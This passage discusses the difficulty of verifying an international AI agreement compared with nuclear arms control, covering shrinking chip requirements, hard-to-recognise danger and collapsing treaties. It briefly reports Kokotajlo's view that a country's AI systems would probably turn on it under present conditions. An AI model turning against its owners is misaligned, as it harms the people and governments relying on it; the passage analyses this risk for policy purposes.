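AI inspectors would also have a harder job over time because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, it would take about 400 chips after five years, which would be much easier to hide.

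Danger is also harder to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas countries would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another to judge when an AI project had become dangerous. But another difference makes an agreement on AI more attractive. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on their owner, but that under present conditions its AI systems would probably turn on it. If its leaders believed this, they would have a reason to slow down even while ahead.

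Agreements between rivals can also collapse. When New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, each country still had its own bomb designs and could keep them secret. If Plan A collapsed, the two countries in it would be racing again, and anyone with enough chips could use every method they had published.
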